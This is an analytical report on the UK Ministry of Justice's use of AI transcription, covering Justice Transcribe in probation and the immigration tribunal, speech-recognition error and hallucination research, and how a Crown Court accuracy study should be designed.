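The study with the setting closest to the Crown Court used UK Supreme Court hearings. In *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings*, Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2022) tested Amazon's commercial recogniser and Whisper on about 12 hours of audio from two cases. Amazon's software transcribed "my lady", which barristers pronounce "mee-lady", as "melody", and "financial order" as "five natural". The researchers then adapted Amazon's software using 43 written judgments and about 81 hours of corrected transcripts from other hearings, and gave it a list of common legal phrases.

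| | Amazon | Whisper | Amazon, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, first case | 8.7% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Word error rate, second case | 16.2% | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| Average | 12.3% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Judges' names correct | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| Case names correct | 69% | 85% | 71% |
| Legal provisions correct | 88% | 95% | 97% |

The adaptation barely changed the average word error rate but greatly improved the recognition of judges' names, so someone who looked only at the error rate would have thought it hardly worth doing. Whisper was still much better at case names. Results differed far more between the two cases than between any two systems, so a trial of AI in the Crown Court that covered only a few hearings could give a good or bad result by luck.

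Whisper may have done better than the table suggests. Legal editors made the training transcripts by correcting the output of Amazon's software. If they made the test transcripts the same way, any Amazon error they missed would count as correct for Amazon, and Whisper would be marked wrong for getting the same words right.

These figures are four years old, and current recognisers would probably do better. But Crown Court trials should be harder to transcribe, because the Supreme Court hears legal argument from a fairly uniform group of speakers, as Saadany and colleagues acknowledge, and it has no jury and normally no witnesses.

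### Text that nobody said

A hallucination is text that the software makes up. It is usually fluent, so it can do more damage than a garbled word. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran the clips through Whisper in April and again in May 2023, then looked for passages that differed between the two runs. They found made-up text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The clips total nearly 40 hours, so this is about four hallucinations an hour in a single run.

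The researchers judged 38% of Whisper's invented passages harmful because they contained violence, made-up people or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as a website address. When one speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". In the transcript of a criminal trial, such a sentence would not be obviously out of place.

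Long pauses made inventions more likely. Inventions were more common in clips of people with aphasia, who pause more, than in the other clips (1.7% against 1.2%). Court hearings also have many pauses, such as when someone looks for a document or a witness tries to compose themselves.

OpenAI has since improved Whisper. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips through it again in December 2023, only 12 of the transcripts still contained invented text. They found none in transcripts of the same clips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies' recognisers, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the test couldn't show where the other recognisers might fail.

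Later work suggests the problem is wider. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR, produced text for 25–29% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system.

Whisper sometimes produces text from sounds that contain no speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested this in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), and the large-v3 version produced text 40.3% of the time, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues used another collection of sounds in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), and the same version produced text 86.9% of the time. These results differ too much for either to predict how often Whisper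 would produce text from coughs and shuffled papers in a courtroom.

This seems to be one of the easier faults to reduce. Aparin and colleagues cut their figure to 27.3% by adjusting the network's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) removed more than 80% of such inventions with no loss of accuracy. Removing silence before recognition should also help. Harrington and colleagues used CrisperWhisper, a model designed to hallucinate less, and found only one such error in 65 minutes, a fifteen-word remark that appeared twice. For ordinary speech, wrong words now look like a bigger problem than invented sentences.

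### A person correcting the machine's draft

In evidence to the Lords committee, Harrington accepted human checking of drafts as an answer to these errors only for fairly clear recordings. The evidence covered police interviews and "forensic audio", meaning poor recordings that parties use as evidence, such as those from hidden microphones. Harrington saw no place for AI in forensic audio at present. In a recording from a noisy pub, one recogniser turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj", and another turned "dragon curry" into "drug coverage". Harrington thought software might produce a first draft of police interviews within a carefully managed process, but that nobody should use its text unchecked.

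A courtroom recording is normally much clearer than one from a pub, so Harrington's conclusion about forensic audio applies only to parts of a hearing, such as when lawyers play a covert recording to the jury. The court's microphones then pick up that recording from the loudspeakers, with the room's echo added.

People make mistakes with such recordings too. Harrington describes a case in which police thought two people were discussing weights of drugs, when they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym.

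Correcting a draft could take less than half as long as typing a transcript from scratch. One transcription company estimates that typing an hour of speech takes about five hours. A checker who listens to the whole recording needs at least one hour. If each correction takes another ten seconds, corrections add 30 minutes for a draft with a 2% error rate and 75 minutes for one with a 5% error rate, so checking would take between an hour and a half and two and a quarter hours in total.

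Real projects can go more slowly. For *LaCour!* (2023), a collection of hearings at the European Court of Human Rights, four student assistants took around ten months to produce the transcripts, and they corrected only the judges' words. They also did other work in that time, so the ten months can't be used to work out an hourly rate for correction.

The checker may miss errors because people who read a transcript while they listen tend to hear what is on the page, an effect psychologists call priming. Harrington describes an experiment in which a speaker said "But yeah, no" and the software wrote "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of participants corrected it. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues mention, fewer than half the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good.

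Training doesn't fully protect against this. Harrington and colleagues, all three of them linguists, took turns correcting CrisperWhisper's output to make the reference transcripts for their study. They missed several errors in the first rounds and needed many drafts. The same effect can affect a judge who approves a transcript, or a victim who reads one with no recording to compare it with.

To get down to the 45 errors an hour that the contract seems to allow, a checker must find half the errors in a draft with a 1% error rate, three quarters at 2% and nine tenths at 5%. If the pilot study's results for names and pronouns held for errors in general, only the 1% draft would come close to the standard. They may not hold, because nonsense is easier to spot than a wrong name or pronoun, and professional transcribers may do better than the study's participants. But the remaining errors would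 tend to be plausible ones, so a corrected transcript could meet the 99.5% standard and still contain more misleading errors than one a person typed from scratch.

One way to reduce the risk is to have two people transcribe a recording independently and compare the results, as some forensic experts do. Doing that for every hearing would cost more than the present system, but doing it for a sample would show how many errors the checkers miss. Another way is to run the audio through the software twice and mark the differences, as Koenecke and colleagues did to find hallucinations. This costs almost nothing and would direct a checker to some of the doubtful passages, but not to mistakes the software makes both times.

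## Justice Transcribe in probation and the immigration tribunal test

Before turning to the Crown Court, the Ministry of Justice tried AI transcription in immigration tribunal hearings and in meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. It has since rolled software out nationally in both settings. No accuracy figure is publicly known for either, so nobody outside the ministry can tell how close the software comes to 99.5%.

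### The immigration tribunal test

The Immigration and Asylum Chamber hears appeals against Home Office decisions, such as refusals of asylum. Its hearings are a reasonable test for transcribing trials, although they have no jury. Lawyers question witnesses, and many of the people appealing speak through an interpreter.

The Law Gazette reported that the test covered hearings and oral judgments. One aim was to help judges, who otherwise take their own notes as they listen. According to Solicitor News' *AI set to invade UK courts*, officials also hoped to speed up manual transcription, produce transcripts where none existed and widen public access to hearings. These additional aims are close to what victims' campaigners want from the Crown Court, but work since has concentrated on judges' notes.

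HMCTS finished the test at the start of 2025. In January 2026 an MP asked how the ministry had assessed AI transcripts in criminal proceedings, and how errors would be identified, challenged and corrected. The courts minister replied in *Criminal Proceedings* (Sackman, 2026) that the tribunal test had "evidenced strong accuracy, and potential efficiency gains". She gave no error rate, number of hearings or definition of accuracy. Many people would call 95% word accuracy strong, but it means ten times as many errors as the 99.5% standard allows. She also gave no breakdown by speaker, so a good average could hide poor results for witnesses who used interpreters.

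Sackman did not name the software either. The Crown Court study examines Justice Transcribe, which the ministry and HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) tested and piloted during 2025, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The immigration tribunal test ended at the start of that year and may well have used different software. If so, even a published accuracy figure would be a poor guide to how Justice Transcribe performs.

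The tribunal pilot that followed did use Justice Transcribe, according to the Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts*. The software transcribes evidence, arguments and oral decisions live and turns them into structured case notes and hearing documents. The unit lists three "pilot signals" but gives no figures for them: judges take fewer notes by hand, documents are ready sooner, and judges spend more time engaging with the parties and the evidence.

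By autumn 2026 the whole chamber had a tool called Judicial Transcribe, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. Its description closely matches that of the pilot tool, so it is probably Justice Transcribe, or a version of it, under another name.

In January the ministry had set conditions for any such expansion. Sackman promised "robust processes" for dealing with errors. Another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings*, added that people would have to review the transcripts and HMCTS would have to define their evidential status, meaning how far a court may rely on them as proof of what somebody said. In June, O'Reilly (2026) repeated in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* that HMCTS would use AI only where it is "appropriate, safe and properly controlled". These conditions are sensible, but no account of how the chamber meets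 them has surfaced. Government bodies are supposed to describe tools like this one in a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Ministry of Justice lists the entry for Judicial Transcribe as in progress.

In practice the main safeguard is the judge, who heard the evidence and can spot errors in the notes. How well this works depends on how much time the judge has. The backlog of asylum appeals reached a record 104,400, nearly double the figure a year earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Immigration judges are also allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to prepare hearings and write decisions. Copilot was not part of the transcription test, but a judge could use both tools on the same case, and a mistake in the notes could pass through a second AI system before reaching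 the decision.

### The AI Action Plan for Justice

Both projects belong to the *AI Action Plan for Justice*, which the Ministry of Justice published in July 2025. Its three priorities are to strengthen the ministry's foundations for AI, embed AI across the justice system, and invest in staff and outside partners. A new team, the Justice AI Unit, is in charge of delivery under a chief AI officer. The team's method, "Scan, Pilot, Scale", is to look for promising uses, try them on a small scale and expand those that work. The plan gives transcription for probation officers as an example of a use worth pursuing.

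The plan called the early tribunal findings "encouraging" and said the government would look at expanding the work if funding allowed, Solicitor News reported. HMCTS's transcription work is also one of 15 AI Exemplars, projects the government has picked from across all departments to show what AI can do for public services. Exemplar status brings attention from ministers, but it isn't evidence that a tool works, and it may make a disappointing result more awkward to publish.

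The Justice AI Unit's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* sets out a plan to lay foundations and achieve "early wins" in the first year, scale up in the second, and use AI across the whole system in the third. Justice Transcribe was the most visible early win.

### How probation officers use it

Probation officers supervise people who are serving sentences in the community or have left prison. They have to keep a record of each meeting, partly because colleagues rely on it to judge how dangerous someone is. In March 2025 the service supervised 241,540 people and had the equivalent of 5,636 full-time staff in the Probation Officer grade, 79% of its target, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). That is a shortage of about 1,500 full-time officers.

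With Justice Transcribe, an officer records the meeting, and the software transcribes the conversation, summarises it and arranges the result as a case record. *Reducing administrative burden for justice professionals with AI transcription*, the project's entry in the government's AI Knowledge Hub, mentions "speech recognition and natural language processing" but names no models. Justice Transcribe's transparency record might name them, but it too is still in progress. A large language model almost certainly writes the summary. If so, the summary could be wrong either because the speech recogniser transcribed a word incorrectly or because the language model misreported a correct transcript.

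The first pilots took place in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. The Justice AI Unit's *Speech AI* reports a 75% reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. It doesn't state how many officers took part, how the time was measured, or whether the time includes checking the notes. It also quotes an officer who had ten appointments in one day and "walked out at 8pm with everything logged", the first time the officer had finished all the notes before going home.

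*Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation, cites the ministry and its AI unit for a reduction of 50%, down from the earlier 75%. A fall like this is common when a tool moves from a few keen volunteers to a whole workforce, but the ministry may also have changed how it measures the time. Without a published method, readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

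In October 2025 Lammy announced that 1,000 officers would get the tool, the Law Gazette reported. The rest received it in February and March 2026. The ministry now gives the total as "over 12,000 probation officers". That is more than twice the number in the Probation Officer grade, so the figure probably includes other staff who supervise people.

Probation staff are also trying a related tool in the courts. A judge may ask the Probation Service for a pre-sentence report on an offender, and the tool turns a recorded interview into draft notes for the report's author to correct. The notes contribute to a report that can affect the sentence, but they aren't a record of a hearing.

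### The hours saved

Since February 2026, the ministry has published figures on use, counted from 7 October 2025. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from the ministry's totals, which are rounded down.

| Count up to | Meetings summarised | Hours at 10 minutes a meeting | Meetings a week since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | over 150,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
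| 2 June 2026 | over 800,000 | 133,333 | 41,000 |
| 29 July 2026 | over 1.2 million | 200,000 | 49,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | over 1.5 million | 250,000 | 45,000 |

The number of meetings comes from the software's logs and is reliable. The number of hours is the number of meetings multiplied by ten minutes. The ministry calculated the first three figures, and the fourth applies the same calculation to its latest total. The ten-minute figure comes from HMPPS's Probation Workforce Transformation team, which described it as "a broad operational assumption". The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) labels the result an "illustrative estimate only" and warns that it ignores differences in the length and type of meeting, in how staff use the tool and in the quality of the summaries.

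Saving ten minutes per meeting is plausible. The officer with ten appointments would save an hour and 40 minutes, which fits the story. But the ten-minute figure fits the other published results only loosely. If ten minutes is 75% of the time an officer used to spend on notes, the notes for a meeting took about 13 minutes; if it is 50%, they took 20. A study that timed a few hundred officers with and without the tool could establish how much time it saves.

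In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice added a forecast that the tool would save staff who manage sentences around 450,000 hours a year. This figure also comes from a model, based on assumptions about how many staff will use the tool, how many meetings they will hold and how long each summary saves. If each summary saves ten minutes, 450,000 hours is equivalent to 2.7 million meetings a year, or about 52,000 a week. Staff averaged about 47,000 a week between 2 June and 14 September, a period that included the summer holidays, so the forecast of use looks about right. The ten-minute saving is doubtful, because if checking the summaries takes up half of it, the total saving also halves.

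Even the full 450,000 hours would save each of the 12,000 staff an average of only 37.5 hours a year, or about one working week. If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, the total is equivalent to about 280 extra staff, or a fifth of the shortage in the Probation Officer grade. That would still be well worth having if the tool is cheap to run, but the ministry's usage reports don't cover its cost.

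The caveats tend to be missing when politicians use the numbers. Civil Service World's *Lammy* (2026) ran the headline claim that the AI rollout "will save 'thousands of days'" of staff time. The Ministry of Justice's August release also gives 200,000 hours twice, once for meetings summarised and once for meetings transcribed. These are almost certainly the same meetings, so adding the two figures would count the saving twice.

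Staff seem to like the tool. By 2 June they had left over 63,000 ratings in the app, averaging 4.7 out of 5. That is about one rating for every 13 meetings, and the ministry points out that the ratings are voluntary and may not represent all users. People who dislike the tool can also stop using it. Recent totals show that the 12,000 staff use it for an average of about four meetings a week each, which suggests that many meetings still take place without it.

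### The National Audit Office case study

The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, published a case study of Justice Transcribe on 14 October 2026. The case study, *Productivity improvement*, is the first in a series of practical examples for civil servants. It follows the project through five stages: finding an opportunity, developing something that meets staff's needs, introducing it at scale, securing the benefits, and making it part of normal work. For each stage, it draws lessons from how the ministry and HMPPS made decisions, governed the project, tested the tool and evaluated it.

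Scottish Legal News summarised the main lessons as involving frontline staff, testing a tool before deploying it widely and using feedback so that the benefits last. Staff reported spending less time writing notes, keeping better records and engaging more effectively with the people they supervise. On this account the project was well run. It went from pilots to a thousand officers and then to everyone within about a year, and staff kept using it, which many government technology projects fail to achieve.

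The case study is weaker evidence that the tool saves a particular amount of time. The National Audit Office classes it as an "insight", a category for learning and good practice that is separate from its value-for-money reviews. Staff reported the benefits listed above. The estimate of 450,000 hours a year also appears in coverage of the case study, where it can look like an auditor's finding, but the ministry had published it four months earlier as its own forecast.

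McClory-Tiarks and colleagues are more sceptical about such tools, though they offer arguments rather than measurements. They point out that checking the output also takes work, which could sometimes outweigh the time saved. They also question whether officers will build better relationships with the people they meet if they stop taking notes, since note-taking may help show that they are listening. And they warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which is likely to be worse when staff are overworked. The 1.5 million summaries show that officers accept the tool, but not how carefully they read its output.

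### From a meeting to a trial

The ministry has good reason to be pleased with Justice Transcribe in probation, but much less reason to expect the same success with trial transcripts, because a summary can be good even when the transcript behind it is poor. A half-hour meeting at 150 words a minute produces 4,500 words. With a word error rate of 5%, a verbatim transcript would contain 225 errors, while the Crown Court standard would allow about 22. A 200-word summary based on that transcript might contain none of the errors, because most will be in passages that the summary leaves out or in words that don't affect the gist.

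Some errors would survive into the summary. A dropped "not" could turn a denial into an admitted breach of licence conditions. The officer was in the room and will probably notice. This is the probation system's best safeguard, and Crown Court transcripts would largely lack it. The person correcting a trial transcript was usually not at the trial, and may be working months later from the recording alone. The judge was there, but reads only some transcripts before release and can't be expected to remember each answer in a ten-day trial.

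The recordings also differ. A supervision meeting normally has two people who take turns, and one of them uses the tool every week and can learn to speak clearly and move the microphone closer. Witnesses in a trial don't get this practice. It is also fairly easy to tell two speakers apart, and a summary, unlike a trial transcript, often doesn't need to show who said what.

The tribunal hearings are a closer match on all of this except the checking. There, too, the judge uses the notes soon after hearing the evidence, and nobody has to certify them as a complete record. An appeal court may need the exact words a judge used to direct a jury, so good notes would not be enough.

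Savings may not carry over either. In probation, the officers who used to write the notes are the ones who save time. In the Crown Court, a private company would no longer do the typing, but someone else might have to do the checking. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a similar shift at Hertfordshire Constabulary, which tried using large language models to write witness statements. This saved time for the officers who took the statements, but prosecutors had to disclose every version the tool produced, which made more work for the force's disclosure officer and the Crown Prosecution Service. AI transcripts that reached judges with more errors than they are used to would similarly add to their work, and judges' time is already one of the ministry's main reasons for limiting free transcripts.

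The ministry's practical experience does carry over. It has shown that it can build a transcription tool, run it securely by its own standards, and support thousands of users. It may also have better data on British speech than almost anyone, since the tool has processed 1.5 million conversations with people from every part of England and Wales. If the law and the ministry's retention rules allow it to keep some recordings, typists could transcribe a few hundred by hand and compare the results with the software's. That would cost little and would give Justice Transcribe its first public error rate, with separate figures for different accents, before anyone tried it on a jury trial.

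## The study announced on 14 April 2026

Two months before the ministry announced its Crown Court study, Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, recommended AI transcription in the second part of his review of the criminal courts. The government had commissioned the review because of the backlog of cases. *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* reports that nearly 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court in September 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019, and that the worst-affected courts were setting trial dates as late as 2030.

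Transcription was a small part of Leveson's review, which made 135 recommendations, and the reasoning on it was brief. The easy-read edition of the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts includes AI translation among its suggestions for running trials, but not AI transcription. Szaniszlo reports in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* that Leveson thought AI tools could produce accurate transcripts faster and at lower cost. Leveson also warned that AI can hallucinate and be biased, and wanted courts to use it only to support human decisions. The Commons Justice Committee had already asked HMCTS in 2022 to look into piloting AI transcription to cut costs, as Robbie Moore reminded MPs in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament).

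Leveson's overview is most specific about AI transcription when it discusses magistrates' courts. He wanted these courts to record their hearings and appeals to be limited to points of law, with AI transcribing the relevant part of the recording. This is easier than transcribing a whole trial for a victim, because the passage is short and the lawyers who were at the hearing can point out mistakes. Leveson would generally keep AI interpreting out of trials and sentencing. The overview sets no such limit on transcription, perhaps because a transcript can be corrected later from the recording, whereas a mistranslated question affects the trial immediately.

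On 24 February David Lammy, the justice secretary, told a Microsoft event in London that he planned to use AI to transcribe more hearings, anonymise material and summarise judgments, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system* (2026). On the same day the ministry gave Parliament its interim response to the second part of the review, in UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026). The response covered AI for scheduling cases, with pilots already running at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts, but did not mention AI transcription, so the ministry had not formally accepted Leveson's recommendation to use it. The ministry promised a full response later.

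Three days later an MP asked how much time the ministry expected to save by using AI to transcribe hearings. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, replied on 9 March that the ministry had not published an estimate, and that the main reason for transcribing hearings was to make justice more open (Parallel Parliament). In January she had instead stressed AI transcription's potential to "drive productivity". These aims can conflict. If AI halved the staff time per transcript but lower prices tripled the number of requests, justice could become more open, but staff would spend 50% more time on transcripts in total.

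### What the ministry committed itself to

In its April press release, the Ministry of Justice committed to a study, led by HMCTS, of how Justice Transcribe could be accurate enough for the courts while making transcription quicker and cheaper. It also committed to using the findings to inform national plans to modernise the courts. The ministry said the findings had the potential to reduce fees significantly, but it did not commit to lowering any fee or to using the tool in the Crown Court.

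"Explore how" is a weaker commitment than "test whether". To find out how a tool could meet a standard, researchers might adjust the software, give it lists of names or try better microphones until the results improve. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the tool is ready unless someone then tests the final version on recordings it hasn't processed before. Two weeks later, Sackman described the aim more neutrally, telling MPs that the findings would "identify what is possible from AI transcription in a Crown court setting", according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 12* (2026).

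The release leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the study. Ministers had given partial answers to some of these questions elsewhere:

| Question left open | Nearest official statement by the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| How many hearings, and of what type? | Crown Court hearings; no number or type |
| Live hearings or existing recordings? | None known |
| How accurate must the text be? | A "similar level" to 99.5% (May 2025); "perfect" (March 2026) |
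| Do some errors count more than others? | None known |
| Who checks the text? | A person must review it (January 2026) |
| When will the study finish? | None known |
| Will HMCTS publish the results? | None known |

Using recordings would let HMCTS cover many courts quickly, without risk to a trial in progress, and it could often compare the output with an existing transcript. Live tests would show whether the equipment works during a hearing, but speech recognisers can make more errors when they receive audio in short pieces. Moore told MPs that some courtrooms still use tape recorders, so a study confined to the best-equipped rooms would overstate how well the software would work across the country.

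The study's timetable matters because victims gain the right to free sentencing remarks in spring 2027, and the ministry's agreement with its transcription suppliers ends that June. If the ministry signs new contracts before the study finishes, it may have to pay for human typing it no longer needs. It could avoid this by agreeing short contracts, or contracts that don't guarantee a volume of work.

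### How others described the study

Several outlets described something further advanced than a study. Police Professional's *AI to be used to produce court transcripts* (2026) called it a pilot, and its headline presented the use of AI as settled. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records* reported that HMCTS "is piloting a new AI transcription service in the Crown Court". People normally receive the service in a pilot, whereas a study could use only old recordings and give no transcripts to anyone outside HMCTS. A victim who read about a pilot might reasonably have tried to join it, but the ministry had not offered a scheme that victims could apply for.

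The ministry had helped cause this confusion. In January Sackman told Parliament that HMCTS "is piloting" how AI transcription could be used across all courts and tribunals, including the criminal courts. The legal press took this at face value, for example in Solicitor News' *AI-Generated Transcripts Piloted in Criminal Proceedings as Government Acknowledges Error Risks*. But the only completed test she described was in the immigration tribunal. The ministry has not explained whether criminal courts were already trying the software in January, or how any such trial relates to the "new study" it announced in April.

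The Law Gazette also reported the ministry as saying that, if the scheme succeeded, victims would receive machine-made transcripts free instead of paying hundreds or thousands of pounds. *His Majesty's Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service* (So, 2026) gave Canadian lawyers a similar account. The only free transcripts mentioned in the press release are of sentencing remarks, available from spring 2027. The ministry had already announced these, and they don't depend on AI. The reporters may have had a briefing that went further, but Sackman said in May that the government had no plans to make other transcripts free, which suggests that the release is more reliable.

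The Law Gazette also asked who besides victims would have access, and noted that AI developers would be keen to get free transcripts. The release refers only to "victims and others who need them".

### The promised safeguards

The ministry made its main promise about errors in Sackman's January answer. The MP James McMurdock had asked how people would identify, challenge and correct errors. She replied that any work to expand AI transcription would "establish robust processes" for all three, but did not explain what the processes would be.

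The promise also applies only to expansion, so HMCTS could complete the study without testing any way to challenge or correct a transcript, and then have to design one as thousands of transcripts started to go out. In March Sackman added a better commitment, that HMCTS would evaluate efficiency, quality and user experience before deciding whether to expand.

To find an error, someone has to compare the text with the audio. Under the present contract, the supplier certifies that each transcript is accurate and complete. If the ministry makes transcripts itself, somebody there will have to certify them, and it's not clear who would be willing to do that for an AI-generated transcript that nobody has checked in full.

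Challenging a transcript requires someone to complain to and access to the recording. Victims receive a PDF, and in July 2025 HMCTS had no technical means of sharing audio files. A victim who remembers an answer differently from the transcript would have little evidence to support the challenge. The defendant has an equal interest in the record, especially in an appeal, and the victim and defendant may disagree about a mumbled word even after listening to it. Someone with authority, presumably the judge, would have to decide.

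A transcript is easy to correct while there is only one copy. Once a victim, a journalist and a defence solicitor have copies, HMCTS needs to know who has them and send each person the corrected version. Otherwise, people could quote different versions of the same evidence in good faith.

### Responses from victims' advocates and lawyers

Claire Waxman, the Victims' Commissioner, called the announcement "a welcome step" and a win for the campaign group Open Justice For All. She welcomed it because transcripts help victims and families understand what happened, take it in at their own pace and recover, and because they make the courts more accountable (*Victims’ Commissioner welcomes AI court transcripts pilot*, 2026). She also urged the government to ensure that victims always receive a clear explanation of a sentence when the judge passes it. AI transcription would do little to help with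 this, since even a perfect transcript arrives afterwards and repeats the legal language the victim heard in court.

Charlotte Schreurs, the founder of Open Justice For All, gave similar reasons in the ministry's release. She welcomed AI "being deployed in court rooms" to make transcripts free and easy to get. The study includes no commitment to deploy AI or make transcripts free, and it covers only the Crown Court, whereas her own case was in a magistrates' court. Her support makes sense if she expects cheaper transcripts to weaken the government's main argument against free ones.

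Lawyers were more guarded. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, said that faster and cheaper transcripts would benefit everyone with an interest in a case, "provided they are accurate". In New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026), she said she expected the research to explore how to verify and guarantee accuracy. The ministry has accepted that people must review the text. On 28 April Sackman told MPs that someone must manually check a summing-up before release, and she gave this "resource intensive" work as a reason not to make summings-up free (TheyWorkForYou). If the same rule applies to text from Justice Transcribe, the cost of checking will remain even though AI does the typing.

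Wheatley also asked how the ministry would protect recordings and transcripts of closed proceedings, from which the court may exclude the public or even some of the parties. At present one supplier transcribes private hearings at a secure unit. The ministry has not said whether Justice Transcribe would handle these hearings, though the justice minister Jake Richards said in the March debate that any AI system must comply with reporting restrictions and protect personal data. The simplest solution would be to leave closed hearings out of the study. They offer little scope for savings because few people are allowed to have the transcripts.

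Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the study but wanted it to assess fairness, confidentiality and staff training as well as accuracy. He cited a recent report on AI transcription by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The Law Society's *Criminal courts backlog* takes the same general view of Leveson's proposals, supporting new technology if it is reliable, fair and good for access to justice. The ministry has given fairness the least attention of Dixon's concerns. None of its statements about the study mentions whether the software works equally well for people with different accents or speech difficulties, although a witness whose words it often gets wrong is at a disadvantage.

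Dixon also asked the courts to keep the audio so that people can check transcripts against it. The current retention periods mostly meet this request, but the minimum after an acquittal is only one year. If a complainant finds what looks like an error 18 months after a not-guilty verdict, the recording may no longer exist. The ministry could fix this cheaply by keeping the audio for as long as it keeps the transcript.

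No public response from the transcription companies or their staff has come to light. They stand to lose work, which would be a reason to discount any objections they made, but they also know from experience which courtrooms have bad microphones and how long a difficult hearing takes to type.

### What a sound study would measure

Leveson recommended that the government evaluate its main reforms from the outset "with a clear baseline". For transcripts, the baseline is the accuracy of human typists, and the ministry has given no figure for it. HMCTS would need to score three transcripts of each hearing: one typed in the usual way, the raw text from Justice Transcribe, and that text after a person has corrected it. The accuracy of the corrected version matters most because victims would probably receive that one.

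Scoring requires a reference transcript that is more accurate than all three. If the reference has errors in 0.5% of its words, flawless AI text would appear to have an error rate of 0.5%. AI text with a true error rate of 0.5% could appear to have 1% and fail a standard it had met. To make a reference more accurate than an ordinary transcript, two typists could transcribe each recording independently, and a third person could settle the differences by listening again.

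#### How many hearings

Error rates vary greatly between hearings, so a hundred hours from a hundred hearings would reveal much more than a hundred hours from two long trials. Suppose that the software's error rate has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 percentage points from one hearing to the next. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error on the average for *n* hearings is about:

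1.96 × 3 / √*n*

With 10 hearings, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points either way, which is too wide to judge a standard of 0.5%. With 150, it is about 0.5 points. Corrected transcripts should vary less than raw ones, so their margin would be smaller. One-hour extracts from 150 hearings would be a reasonable sample. Typing each extract twice would cost about £49,000 before VAT at eScribers' cheapest rate, which is small compared with the £22.1 million agreement with suppliers.

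A random sample would still contain too few of the hardest cases. If one hearing in ten used an interpreter, a sample of 150 would include only 15 such hearings, and the margin for them would be about 1.5 points. HMCTS would have to add hearings with interpreters, strong regional accents, witnesses on video links and poor recordings, and report the results for each group separately. It should also report separate results for judges, lawyers, witnesses and defendants.

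#### Which errors

The study should keep a separate count of errors that change the meaning. HMCTS would have to define these errors before it looks at any results. They might include a missing or added "not", a wrong name, date or number, an invented phrase, and words attributed to the wrong speaker.

Such errors should be rare in a corrected transcript, so their rate is hard to measure. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an error never occurs in *n* hours, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n* an hour. If 150 hours of corrected transcript contained no serious error, the true rate would probably be below one in 50 hours, or about one in a ten-day trial. No sample could show that transcripts are "perfect", the standard Richards wanted.

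HMCTS could also plant errors in some of the drafts to measure how well people check them. If checkers found 160 of 200 planted errors, about a fifth of similar errors would probably survive in real transcripts. The planted errors would have to be plausible, and HMCTS would have to remove any that were missed.

Redaction errors need to be counted separately from other errors. A rape complainant's name may be one word in a transcript of 10,000, so failing to remove it would break the law but barely affect any overall measure of accuracy. Lammy's plan to use AI for anonymising material makes a separate count more urgent, because the same system might then miss a name that a human transcriber would have recognised from the case papers.

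#### Whose time

The study should add up the hours that court staff, checkers and judges spend on each transcript, including time spent on complaints after release, because the time between order and delivery is easy to measure but doesn't show how much work was done. A narrower count could miss work that moves to someone else. PROBabLE Futures' *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Levesons Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) describes this problem with police witness statements, which were produced more quickly but left prosecutors with more to review.

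The study should report judges' hours separately because judges are scarce. Suppose an AI draft saves three hours of typing but adds 20 minutes to the judge's review. The transcript would cost less, but the victim might wait longer for it, and the judge would have 20 fewer minutes to spend on the backlog that Leveson was trying to reduce.

Finally, HMCTS should publish its pass mark before it sees the results, and publish the results whatever they are. Someone other than the team that built Justice Transcribe should choose the test recordings, keep them from the developers and score the transcripts.

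## The study in Parliament's argument over transcripts

The ministry announced its study a day before the House of Lords debated access to transcripts, and ministers cited it over the next two weeks as a reason not to legislate yet. Opposition parties put forward four proposals on transcripts in two bills that spring, and all four failed.

| Proposal | What it would have required | Outcome in 2026 |
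|---|---|---|
| Lords Amendment 1, Victims and Courts Bill | Free routes to verdict and bail decisions for victims within 14 days | Commons rejected it on 25 March; Lords gave way on 15 April |
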